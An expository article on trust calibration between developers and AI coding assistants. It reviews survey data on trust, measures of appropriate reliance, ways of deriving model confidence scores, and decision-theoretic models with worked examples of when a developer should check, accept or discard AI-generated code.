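# Trust calibration between developers and AI systems: when model confidence affects reliance

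## What do trust, reliance and confidence mean in AI-assisted programming?

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how reliable that system is. The idea comes from research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls. It now matters in programming because developers get much of their code from AI systems, and some of that code is wrong. Developers must decide whether to accept, check, change or discard each piece of code, and they don't have time to check everything with equal care. One proposal is for the AI to give a confidence value with its code, such as "90% likely to be correct", so that developers can more carefully check the code that is most likely to be wrong.

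Far more developers say they use AI than say they trust it. The best-known figures come from the yearly survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Stack Overflow (2025) found that 84% of respondents used AI tools in development or planned to (about 79% already did). Only 33% trusted the accuracy of the output, while 46% distrusted it, and 3% trusted it "highly". The most common complaint, from 66%, was about solutions that are almost right. These errors take longer to deal with, because a developer can immediately reject code that crashes but has to study code that nearly works.

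A year later the survey put the question differently. Stack Overflow (2026) asked how much people trust the output of AI tools or agents, and most of the answers on offer named a condition. The 14,304 responses fell out like this:

| When respondents trust AI output | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not for important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
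| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, important decisions included | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or no use of AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four favourable answers to get 87% with "some level of trust", and calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before. The two figures are not comparable, because respondents rated their trust on a scale from high trust to high distrust in 2025 but said when they trust AI in 2026. Someone who trusts AI only with low-risk tasks is counted in the 87%, but could easily have ticked "somewhat distrust" a year earlier. The source of the 31% is also unclear, because the 2025 results page gives 33% and the company's summary from that year, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), gives 29%. That summary reported a fall in trust from 40%, but the answer options had changed then too. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward*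 (2026) mentions that the 2025 survey added a neutral answer, which drew responses away from the others.

The usage figures also need care. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), an article by a software training firm, reports that 83% of respondents use at least one AI tool at work. But Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that the 2026 survey replaced a yes-or-no question with a list of tools to tick, and that respondents are volunteers, with frequent Stack Overflow visitors more likely to take part. The surveys are therefore poor evidence of a trend in trust. They are better evidence that most respondents use AI but very few trust it without conditions, since this appears under both wordings. In 2026, the most common condition by a wide margin was that the output be easy to check.

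### Attitudes and actions

A developer can use a tool every day and still distrust it. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the system will do the job. Reliance is what a person does with an output, such as pasting it into a program or approving it for release. A developer with a deadline may accept code she doubts, while another who trusts the same assistant may still run every test because his team requires it. Survey figures on use don't measure reliance either, because someone who asks a chatbot for three suggestions and rejects them all still counts as a user. The Stack Overflow figures therefore cover use and attitude, but don't show how often developers accept code they should have rejected or reject code they should have accepted.

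Research on programming has often blurred these terms. *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (Khati, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 studies of trust in large language models (the kind of AI behind today's coding tools) for software engineering and 70 papers from the wider literature on trust, and surveyed 25 practitioners. It concluded that software engineering researchers define trust loosely and measure it inconsistently. Its own typical example of a trust relation is a programmer who accepts or rejects a snippet from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. But accepting a snippet is an act of reliance, and a study that counts acceptance as trust cannot test whether a change in trust leads to a change in acceptance.

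Automation research has two older terms for reliance that goes wrong. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for over-reliance, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions, and "disuse" for leaving automation idle when it would have helped. Lee and See (2004) give an example of each in *Trust in Automation*. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. In programming, merging a faulty change without reading it is misuse, and spending an hour rewriting a function that the assistant had got right is disuse.

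Lee and See argued that trust guides reliance, especially when automation is too complex for its users to understand completely. Large language models are this complex. Developers cannot inspect a model and work out in advance which functions it will get wrong, so they have to judge it by a general impression, which needs to be accurate. Trust calibration is the accuracy of that impression. In *The more you know*, a study of automated driving, Kraus et al. (2019) describe calibrated trust as trust that corresponds exactly to a system's real capabilities, an idea they credit to Muir (1987). They take the absence of misuse and disuse as its sign.

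In programming, an AI assistant has no single level of reliability for trust to match. Khati and colleagues describe a developer who is happy to leave boilerplate (routine, repetitive code) to a model but hesitates to let it generate tests, and both attitudes may be accurate. Trust also guides reliance without fully determining it. A developer can know exactly how often an assistant errs and still approve a change without checking it properly at the end of the week. Appropriate reliance, which means making the best use of the AI's output and one's own judgement given what one can know at the time, therefore takes more than well-calibrated trust.

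### Where developers meet AI output

Reliance takes different forms in different tools. With an *inline completion*, the editor shows a few words or lines of grey text ahead of the cursor. The developer accepts the text with one keystroke or rejects it by continuing to type. Developers may make this choice hundreds of times a day, spending a second or two on each, and they usually have the surrounding code in mind.

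A *chat answer* takes longer to read and mixes code with explanation. The developer copies what seems useful, often with edits, and can also rely on the explanation alone, for instance by accepting its account of a bug's cause. The explanation may sound doubtful or certain, with or without good reason.

A *coding agent* is an AI system that reads a codebase, runs commands and changes files over many steps. It may stop and ask for permission before some of these steps, such as installing a package or deleting a directory. The developer then has to judge whether the command is correct, what else it might do and whether anyone could undo it. A developer can delete a bad code completion in a moment but may be unable to recover a deleted database.

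Agents often deliver their work as a *pull request*, a proposed set of code changes that someone reviews before it becomes part of a project. A pull request can change dozens of files, and the reviewer may not have watched any of the agent's steps. Reviewing one is less of a yes-or-no decision, since the reviewer can approve one part, question another and ask for a test. Lee and See also observed that reliance on automation in general often comes in degrees.

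Developers are using agents more. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37% of respondents to a smaller survey in April 2026 used AI agents at work every day, up from 14% in 2025. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that, in the main survey, coding agents (66%) had edged ahead of chatbots (63%) among people who use AI. Those developers used AI mostly to generate code in areas they already knew (67%) and to debug (61%). Only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. This pattern fits the answers about trust, since people can check code most easily in familiar areas, and mistakes in live systems tend to do the most harm.

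### Where a confidence value comes from

Model confidence is a number or phrase that expresses how likely a model's output is to be right. It can come from the model itself or from another source. Someone first has to define "right". It might mean that the developer would keep a completed line, that a function passes its tests, or that a pull request needs no fixes. A developer can't make much use of a confidence of 80% without knowing which definition applies.

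The confidence measure that takes the least extra computation comes from the model's own *token probabilities*. A language model writes code in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and at every step it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole text. This product shrinks as the text gets longer, whatever the quality of the code. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a text of 50 tokens has a probability of about 0.61, and one of 200 tokens about 0.13. Toolmakers can correct for this by averaging over the tokens. Even then, token probabilities measure how likely the model was to write this particular text. A correct function can take many forms, with other variable names or another kind of loop, and the probability is spread over all of them. A low value may mean only that the model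 had several good options.

A developer can also ask the model how confident it is. The model then generates a *stated confidence*, such as "85%" or "I'm fairly sure", in the same way as it generates any other text. This works with any chat tool because it needs no access to the model's internals. A stated confidence can refer to the whole task, which a token probability cannot do directly, but there is no guarantee that "85%" is related to how often the model succeeds.

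*Agreement between repeated samples* takes more computing. The tool gives the model the same request many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how many of the results agree. Two correct programs may have almost no lines in common, so for code it makes sense to run the candidates on the same inputs and compare the outputs. If 18 of 20 candidates behave alike, the shared behaviour gets a score of 90%. This method can miss mistakes that the model makes consistently. For example, if the model misreads the request in the same way each time, all 20 candidates will agree on the wrong behaviour.

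The remaining option is a *separately trained estimator*, a second model that learns from past outputs to predict whether new ones are right. It may use the code, the request, or the first model's internal state as input. If it is trained on test results, it learns to predict whether code passes tests, whereas training on records of which suggestions developers accepted makes it predict acceptance. In the second case, if developers often accept wrong code, the estimator will learn to score that code highly.

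Developers see little of a model's confidence in everyday work. Mainstream assistants and agents, including GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, have usually presented code without a probability, so the only sign of doubt is the wording of the accompanying text. One exception is Cognition, which added a coloured confidence rating to its coding agent Devin in 2025. Some model providers also return token probabilities through their APIs, which toolmakers can access but developers working in an editor normally cannot. A tool can also act on a score without displaying it, for example by holding back low-scoring completions.

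### Calibration and separation

"Calibrated" has different meanings for trust and confidence. A person's trust is calibrated when her expectations match the system's reliability. Confidence scores are calibrated when each score equals the proportion of outputs with that score that are right, so 80% of the outputs given a confidence of 80% are right. In symbols, P(right | confidence = *p*) = *p* for every value of *p*.

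A model's confidence can be well calibrated when a developer's trust is not, and the reverse. A model may give perfectly calibrated values to a developer who ignores them, or who reads 80% as "fine" and never looks further. Another assistant may present every answer as certain, but a developer who has used it for months may have learned to discount that and correctly expect about one answer in five to fail.

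Even calibrated confidence may be of no help in choosing what to check. Imagine ten outputs, eight right and two wrong, and three ways of scoring them:

| Outputs | Right? | Flat score | Graded score | Low-reading score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | Yes | 80% | 100% | 40% |
| Three | Yes | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Two | No | 80% | 60% | 30% |

The flat score is perfectly calibrated, since it gives all ten outputs 80% and eight of them are right. But it doesn't help a developer choose which outputs to check. A developer with time to check five has to pick them at random, and on average will find one of the two errors. The graded score is also calibrated, since all five outputs at 100% are right and so are three of the five at 60%. With this score, the developer can check the five at 60%, find both errors, and leave the rest alone.

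The flat score lacks separation, which is how well a score ranks right outputs above wrong ones. A common measure of separation is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. The flat score gets 0.5, which is no better than chance, and the graded score gets about 0.81.

The low-reading score gets a perfect 1.0 because it ranks every right output above every wrong one, but it is badly calibrated. A developer who took it at face value would think each of the ten outputs was more likely wrong than right. Once someone has compared enough scores with results, this is easy to fix by relabelling 40% as 100% and 30% as 0%, which makes the score calibrated and keeps the perfect separation. Relabelling can't make the flat score separate right outputs from wrong ones, because all ten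 would still share the same number.

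## When is reliance on an AI output appropriate?

Most studies call reliance appropriate when people accept the AI's correct advice and reject its incorrect advice. In *A Survey of AI Reliance*, Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues (2024) call it over-reliance when people follow incorrect advice and under-reliance when they don't follow correct advice.

This definition leaves out what the person would have done without the AI. Suppose a developer believes a function can handle an empty list, the assistant agrees, and both are wrong. Her final answer matches wrong advice, so it counts as over-reliance, even though she would have made the same mistake alone.

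### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, get around this by having people answer twice. Participants answer alone, see the AI's advice, and then give a final answer. The researchers count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right. They calculate two rates:

- *Relative AI reliance* = cases where the person switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
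- *Relative self-reliance* = cases where the person kept a right answer against the AI's wrong one ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Both rates run from 0 to 1, and a person who scores 1 on both follows the AI exactly when she should. Schemmer and colleagues consider this a theoretical goal, because some AI errors are random and nobody could spot them.

The two rates need to be interpreted together. Someone who always follows the AI has a relative AI reliance of 1 and a relative self-reliance of 0. Someone who follows it in a random 30% of disagreements has rates of 0.3 and 0.7. The rates add up to 1 whenever a person follows the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong, so only a sum above 1 is a sign that the person can tell good advice from bad.

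Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They picked the reviews so that the AI classified half of them correctly. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and the other also saw the words that had influenced it highlighted. Without highlights, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. With highlights, relative AI reliance rose to 38.9% (p = 0.05), while relative self-reliance stayed about the same at 69.5%.

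Participants in the first group switched to the AI's answer in 29.6% of the cases where switching helped and in 28.1% of the cases where it hurt. They kept their own answer in the other 71.9% of the cases where switching hurt, which the paper takes as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But they kept it almost as often when switching would have helped, so they mostly stuck with their first answer either way. With highlights, the gap between the two switching rates grew to about 8 percentage points, which is weak evidence of better judgement.

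### Complementary performance

The two rates don't show how high they must be for reliance to be appropriate. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if it achieves *complementary performance*, which means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Their participants didn't achieve this. The group with highlights was right 56.3% of the time with advice and 53.9% without it, and assisted and unassisted accuracy didn't differ significantly overall.

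Complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone, is rare. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) lists 29 results from experiments where an AI explained its advice. In 21 of them, the team did not achieve complementary performance. In three more, it did so with or without the explanations. The five clear successes all involved explanations that people could use to verify the answer, such as a path drawn through a maze.

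Complementary performance is a sensible goal for a team, but a poor test of one person's reliance, because it also depends on how good the person and the AI are. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who classify images with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell when it is right, and otherwise they classify the image themselves. Avery goes from 80% accuracy alone to 82% with the AI, while Blake goes from 50% to 55%. They rely on the AI equally well, yet Avery's final accuracy is 27 points higher. Sometimes even the best policy can't produce complementary performance. If an assistant is more reliable than a developer on every kind of question she can distinguish, she should always follow it, and the team will do exactly as well as the assistant.

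### Bad luck and bad judgement

A deeper problem with the common definition is that it judges decisions by their outcomes. Fok and Weld describe two identical loan applications on which an AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so by this definition following the advice was appropriate in only one case, even though the lender could not tell them apart. Fok and Weld call this *outcome-graded* reliance and prefer a *strategy-graded* version, in which a person should follow the AI if it is expected to do better than she would. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) likewise argues that a definition must allow for how little the decision-maker knew at the time.

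Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) add in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that judging reliance by outcomes can lead researchers to contradict themselves. In many experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests people should have followed the AI more. But when researchers sort the mistakes, they often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, and they report over-reliance.

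The same behavior can look like both over-reliance and under-reliance. Suppose a developer and an assistant answer yes-or-no questions about code, such as whether a change will break an existing feature. They disagree on 100 questions, and the assistant is right on 60 of them. The developer follows the assistant in 70 cases, but she picks those cases no better than chance. On average, she gets 42 right by following the assistant and 12 right by keeping her own answer, for a total of 54. She accepts wrong advice 28 times and rejects right advice 18 times, which looks like over-reliance. But she would have gotten 60 right by always following the assistant, which looks like under-reliance.

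### Comparing a decision with the best one available

Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often a person follows the AI from how well she chooses when to follow it. They start with the *reliance level*, the probability that she goes with the AI when the two of them disagree:

γ = P(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ own answer)

The developer's reliance level is 0.7. Whether that is too high depends on what she could have achieved with the information she had.

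Suppose she can see a cue, such as whether the question is about a popular library or her company's own code. Of the 100 disagreements, 50 are about the popular library, and the assistant is right in 45 of them. It is right in only 15 of the other 50.

1. The *rational baseline* is the best score she could get without looking at individual cases. Always following the assistant gives 60 and never following it gives 40, so the baseline is 60.
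2. The *rational benchmark* is the best score she could expect if she used everything she could see. She would follow the assistant on the popular library (45 right) and herself on the company's code (35 right), for a total of 80. This policy follows the assistant half the time, so the appropriate reliance level is 0.5.
3. The difference between benchmark and baseline, here 20 points, is the most she can gain by choosing case by case. It serves as the unit for her losses.
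4. The best score at her actual reliance level comes from following the assistant in 70 well-chosen cases. She would follow it on all 50 library questions (45 right) and on 20 of the others (6 right), and trust herself on the last 30 (21 right). That makes 72.
5. The *reliance loss* is the cost of following the assistant too often or too rarely: (80 − 72) / 20 = 0.4.
6. The *discrimination loss* is the cost of following it in the wrong cases: (72 − 54) / 20 = 0.9.

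Her losses add up to 1.3. A total above 1 means she did worse than the baseline, so she would have done better with a blanket rule. She over-relies, since she follows the assistant in 70 cases and the best policy follows it in 50, but more than two thirds of her loss comes from ignoring the cue.

The same calculation for other policies shows why it matters which loss is larger:

| Policy | Cases where she follows the AI | Score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
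|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the cue | 50 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the AI in the 70 best cases | 70 | 72 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Always follow the AI | 100 | 60 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Follow the AI in 70 cases, ignoring the cue | 70 | 54 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Follow the AI in 50 cases, ignoring the cue | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Never follow the AI | 0 | 40 | 2.0 | 0 |

If the developer responds to a warning about over-reliance by following the assistant in 50 cases chosen at random, her reliance level will be exactly right but her score will be lower than before. Something like this may happen in real experiments. *To rely or not to rely?* (2025) tested three ways of modifying a language model's advice with 400 people who answered logic questions and estimated quantities from images. The changes reduced over-reliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. Guo and colleagues warn that, in practice, trying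 to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

Even the best policy in the table accepts wrong advice 5 times and rejects right advice 15 times. The common definition counts all 20 as failures of reliance, though nobody with the same information could expect to do better. The benchmark leaves these errors out of the developer's losses because they are bad luck.

### Old experiments, new diagnoses

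Guo and colleagues applied their framework to data from three earlier experiments. In the first, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice logic questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations didn't improve results and suspected that they made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more than they should have, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of their loss was discrimination loss, so telling them to trust the AI less would not have fixed the main problem. They achieved complementary performance but captured only a small part of the possible gain.

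In another experiment on fake hotel reviews, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely higher than the baseline. Guo and colleagues consider the experiment poorly suited to studying complementary performance because there was almost nothing to gain from combining the participants' judgments with the AI's. They also compared participants who saw a heatmap of influential words with participants who learned the AI's overall accuracy. Reliance loss was similar in both groups, but those who learned the AI's accuracy had less discrimination loss.

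Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Participants who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a reliance level closer to the appropriate one than the others did, but their discrimination loss was slightly higher. Answering first may therefore help people follow an AI about as often as they should without helping them choose when to follow it.

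These results depend on how well researchers can estimate the benchmark. Every hotel review is different, so there is no simple way to count how often the AI is right about similar reviews. Guo and colleagues treated the observed results as the true probabilities, which can credit the ideal decision-maker with knowledge that nobody had beforehand. In the extreme case, where each item appears only once, this would bring back the hindsight that the framework should remove. They acknowledge that this method gives an upper bound, and they reached the same conclusions when they grouped similar cases together. Still, we should be less confident in the exact size of a discrimination loss than in the finding that it is much larger than the reliance loss.

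### How recent studies measure reliance

Few researchers have moved away from judging by outcomes. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Ten used the common definition and ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two asked whether the AI's influence on a decision was beneficial or harmful. Most studies reported several measures:

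| Measure | Studies (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| How often the final decision matches the AI's | 8 |
| How often people switch to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 8 |
| Accuracy after an initial disagreement | 5 |

The switching rate is the same quantity as Guo and colleagues' reliance level. It measures how often people followed the AI, but determining how often they should have requires a benchmark.

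Studies can also use the same name for different measures. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as the number of right answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the AI, divided by all initial disagreements. The developer in the example did this 28 times in 100, so her over-reliance is 28%. Other researchers divide by the number of times the AI was wrong, which was 40, and would report 70% for the same behaviour. Campagner and colleagues (2026) list more formulas, including the ratio of correct to incorrect disagreements with the AI. A reader therefore has to check what each paper divides by before comparing their over-reliance figures.

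An overall score for appropriate reliance can also rise without people getting better at telling right advice from wrong. If an AI is usually right, people can improve their score just by following it more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that combines several kinds of data, explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which isn't a significant difference. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, because the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI didn't differ significantly between right and wrong advice.

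Twenty of the 22 studies had participants answer before they saw the advice, because most of the measures need a first answer. The reanalysis of Fogliato and colleagues' data suggests that this procedure can itself change how much people rely on the AI. Twenty studies used laypeople or crowd workers (people paid online for small tasks), and seven only simulated the AI. The tasks included diagnosing patients, approving loans and identifying birds, but none involved programming. Raees and Papangelis note that most tasks involved classification, where each answer is right or wrong, and that researchers have barely studied how to measure appropriate reliance on generative AI.

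### Applying the measures to code

Some programming decisions fit these measures well. If an assistant reports a bug in a function that a reviewer thought was fine, either the assistant or the reviewer is right. Researchers could record many such disagreements and calculate everything in the worked example.

Appropriate reliance is harder to judge for generated code, because Guo and colleagues assume that the person can produce her own answer, and a developer who asks for a function usually has none. Researchers could make her write the function first, but then she would have no reason to ask for it. It would also be hard to tell when the two versions disagree, since two correct functions can look completely different. The nearest equivalent to her own answer is the code she would have written, including its likely bugs and the time it would have taken. Her reliance is then appropriate if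 using the AI's code has a better expected result than writing her own. The framework can handle this comparison in principle, because its scores can include time and the severity of errors, but researchers would have to estimate the quality of code that was never written.

Studies of coding assistants often count accepted suggestions. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) cites a study of GitHub Copilot in which developers rejected about 70% of suggestions. The paper describes the rejected suggestions as unhelpful, but developers can reject good code too. Developers at ZoomInfo accepted about a third of suggestions, according to *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025). That rate could be too high or too low, depending on how many of the suggestions were better than what the developers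 would have typed.

Code can also be partly right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, name this as one reason why older measures don't transfer easily to language models. If a developer accepts a 40-line function with one bad line, she has relied correctly on 39 lines and wrongly on one, but the bad line may make the whole function useless. Scoring her reliance line by line misses that effect, and scoring it by whole functions misses the case where she spots the bad line and fixes it. Ibrahim and colleagues' example of over-reliance is a programmer who accepts code with security flaws even though she has the information or expertise to act differently. This condition resembles Guo and colleagues' benchmark because it concerns what she was in a position to know.

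The framework's largest gap is that developers can do more than accept or reject code. They can edit it, which produces a result that is neither the AI's answer nor their own. Guo and colleagues concede that their two-way choice doesn't suit every real situation. The framework also treats the available information as fixed, but developers can get new information by running tests, reading the documentation or asking a colleague. Looking at the cue in the worked example took no effort, whereas checking code can take a lot of time. *"My productivity is boosted, but ..."* (2025) cites research suggesting that developers may spend more than half of their coding time verifying AI suggestions.

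A developer who accepts a function after testing it and one who accepts it unread have the same reliance level, because both used the AI's code. Whether either decision was appropriate depends on how much effort a check would take and how likely it would be to change the decision. Accepting unread code can be the better choice if a mistake would be easy to fix later. Even when it is the worse choice, it may cause no problems if the developer is lucky.

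## When could a confidence value change what a developer should do?

A confidence value is useful to a developer only if it changes what she does, such as leading her to skip a check she would otherwise have made. Whether she should skip it depends on how long the check takes, how likely it is to find an error, and how much harm a missed error would do.

### The accept-or-check model

Suppose an assistant gives a developer some code that is right with probability *p*. She can accept it unread or check it first. Four other quantities matter:

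- *c* is the verification cost, the time a check takes.
- *d* is the probability that a check finds an error if there is one.
- *r* is the cost of repairing an error she has found.
- *L* is the cost of an error that nobody notices until the code is in use.

If she accepts the code unread, she loses *L* whenever it is wrong. If she checks, she pays *c* every time. When the code is wrong, she either finds the error and pays *r*, or misses it and still loses *L*. The expected costs are:

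- Accept unread: (1 − p) × L
- Check first: c + (1 − p) × [d × r + (1 − d) × L]

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that checking pays when

(1 − p) × d × (L − r) > c

The left side is what a check saves on average. It multiplies the chance of an error by the chance of finding it and by the difference between repairing it now and suffering it later. Solving for *p* gives a threshold. Accepting unread code is best only when

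p > 1 − c / [d × (L − r)]

Say a check takes 5 minutes and finds 80% of errors, a repair takes 20 minutes, and an unnoticed error wastes 200 minutes. The threshold below which checking saves time is then 1 − 5/144, or about 0.965. If the assistant is right 90% of the time and the developer knows nothing more about any single output, she should check everything. Checking and repairs would take her an average of 10.6 minutes per output, including time lost to errors she misses, while accepting everything would lose her 20. Checking saves time even at 90% accuracy because an unnoticed error wastes 40 times as long as a check takes.

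### Two calibrated scores, one of them useless

Now the assistant adds a confidence score. A *wide* score gives half the outputs 0.99 and the other half 0.81. A *narrow* score gives half 0.95 and half 0.85. Both scores are calibrated and average 0.9.

With the wide score, the developer can accept the 0.99 outputs unread and lose an expected 2 minutes on each. She still checks the 0.81 outputs, which take 15.6 minutes each. Her average time per output falls from 10.6 minutes to about 8.8, or by roughly a sixth.

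The narrow score saves her no time. Even 0.95 is below the threshold, so she should still check every output. The score contains some information, since its area under the ROC curve is 0.64 (the wide score's is 0.75), but not enough to change any decision. If she decides that 95% is good enough and stops checking those outputs, her average time rises to 11.7 minutes, and she would have been better off without the score.

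The wide score is useful only in some situations too:

| Situation | Threshold | Best policy without a score | Cost without score (min) | Cost with wide score (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check takes 0.5 minutes | 0.997 | Check all | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Check takes 5 minutes | 0.965 | Check all | 10.6 | 8.8 |
| Check takes 14 minutes | 0.903 | Check all | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Check takes 25 minutes | 0.826 | Accept all | 20.0 | 18.8 |
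| Check takes 30 minutes | 0.792 | Accept all | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Check takes 5 minutes, but a missed error costs only 30 | 0.375 | Accept all | 3.0 | 3.0 |

A half-minute check is worth doing even on code that is 99% likely to be right. If a missed error takes up 30 minutes of the developer's time, that is only 10 minutes more than an error she catches, so even the 0.81 outputs aren't worth a 5-minute check. The score saves the most time when a check takes about 14 minutes, because without it she would hardly know whether to check. Many respondents to Stack Overflow's 2026 survey trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, or only for low-risk tasks, and a confidence value helps least in those two cases.

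The share of errors a check finds matters as much as the time it takes. If a 5-minute check found only 10% of errors, the threshold would fall to 0.72 and the developer should accept everything, even though she wants to avoid a 200-minute error, because the check would rarely catch it.

A useful score must therefore vary in a way that separates right outputs from wrong ones. It must also move some outputs across the threshold, which the narrow score fails to do. Finally, it must add to what the developer already knows, which in the example so far has been nothing.

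The model also rests on the assumption that she has time for every worthwhile check. If she can check only half the outputs, the narrow score becomes useful. The expected time per output is 15.3 minutes if she picks which ones to check at random, but 11.7 if she checks the half scored 0.85. A shortage of time has a similar effect to making each check take longer, because doing one check now means skipping another.

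### When discarding is an option

Developers can also discard the AI's code and write their own. Suppose that would take 33 minutes and produce correct code. Checking the AI's code takes longer than that when *p* is below 0.5, so the developer should discard outputs below 0.5, check those between 0.5 and 0.965, and accept the rest.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, prove that a policy of this shape is optimal whenever the score is calibrated. They study systems that combine an unreliable check that takes few resources, such as a model's own confidence, with a resource-intensive one, such as inspection by a person. Their policy minimises a weighted sum of resource-intensive checks, wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected. Besides calibration, a good score needs what they call *sharpness*, meaning it is often close to 0 or 1, and the narrow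 score isn't sharp enough.

Calibration is a strong assumption, so Kiyani and colleagues also designed an algorithm that works without it. The algorithm adjusts its two thresholds based on the results of the expensive checks. It also sends a small random share of the high-scoring and low-scoring answers for an expensive check. Without these random checks, a developer who never looks at high-scoring code would get no evidence about whether high scores are still as reliable as they were.

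An earlier model left out checking altogether. In Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, a person either accepts the AI's answer or solves the task herself. A right decision earns 1, a mistake costs β, and solving the task takes effort worth λ. If she is right with probability *a* when she works alone, she should accept when

confidence ≥ a − λ / (1 + β)

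Suppose a developer is never wrong when she works out an answer herself, but the effort takes away half the value of a right answer. If a mistake loses as much as a right answer gains, she should accept any AI answer with confidence above 0.75. As mistakes become more harmful, this threshold rises towards her own accuracy.

The AI's overall accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to its usefulness. The person redoes everything below the threshold, so the AI's accuracy there doesn't matter. Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to maximise the team's payoff instead of the classifiers' accuracy. On one artificial dataset, the payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654 although accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points. But on all four real datasets, which covered lending, reoffending and hospital deaths, the payoff calculated from actual outcomes went down. The argument still holds, but these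 experiments give little reason to think that training this way makes an AI more useful.

### How much checking a score can save

In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026), an independent researcher, measured how much checking a reviewer could skip on financial document work by using model confidence. Four language models did six tasks, such as extracting the terms of a fund or reconciling account balances. A simulated reviewer checked the least confident outputs first and stopped when no more than 1% of all items would still be wrong. Ahuja set the stopping point on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

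Without stated confidence, the reviewer had to check everything. When the models had to cite their sources and state their confidence, the share the reviewer had to check fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 setups. Having the models also review their own work lowered the share to 44%, but it took about twice as long, and errors exceeded the limit in one more setup.

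The confidence values alone probably account for only part of these savings. The 100% figure follows from the design, because the simulated reviewer had only confidence to go by, whereas a real one would know that some tasks are easier than others. The models extracted fund terms without error, so a reviewer could have skipped that task whatever the score. The area under the ROC curve averaged only 0.63 across tasks, about the same as for the narrow score. When the models summarised real company filings, it was 0.52, hardly better than chance.

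### What the developer already knows

In decision theory, the *value of information* is the difference between the best expected result someone could achieve with the information and the best she could achieve without it. In the worked example, the wide score is worth 1.8 minutes per output and the narrow score is worth nothing. The value can't be negative, since an ideal decision-maker can always ignore information that doesn't help her.

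A developer already has some information of her own, so the more relevant question is what the score adds to it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, define the *complementary* value of a signal *V* for a person who already makes decisions *D* as

R(D and V) − R(D)

where R is the best expected payoff an ideal decision-maker could get from the information in brackets. The person's decisions stand in for her knowledge, on the assumption that any knowledge she uses will show up in what she decides.

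Suppose the wide score gives 0.99 to boilerplate and 0.81 to everything else, but the developer already knows that the assistant gets boilerplate right. Even without the score, she skips those checks and spends 8.8 minutes per output. The score is as accurate as before, but it has no complementary value because it doesn't change what she checks.

A weak score can also be more useful when combined with other evidence. Suppose the developer has a hunch about each output that is exactly as informative as the narrow score, and their errors are independent. Neither alone justifies skipping a check. But when both are favourable, which happens for about a quarter of outputs, the code is right 97.6% of the time. She can accept those outputs without reading them, which reduces her average time per output from 10.6 minutes to 10.2.

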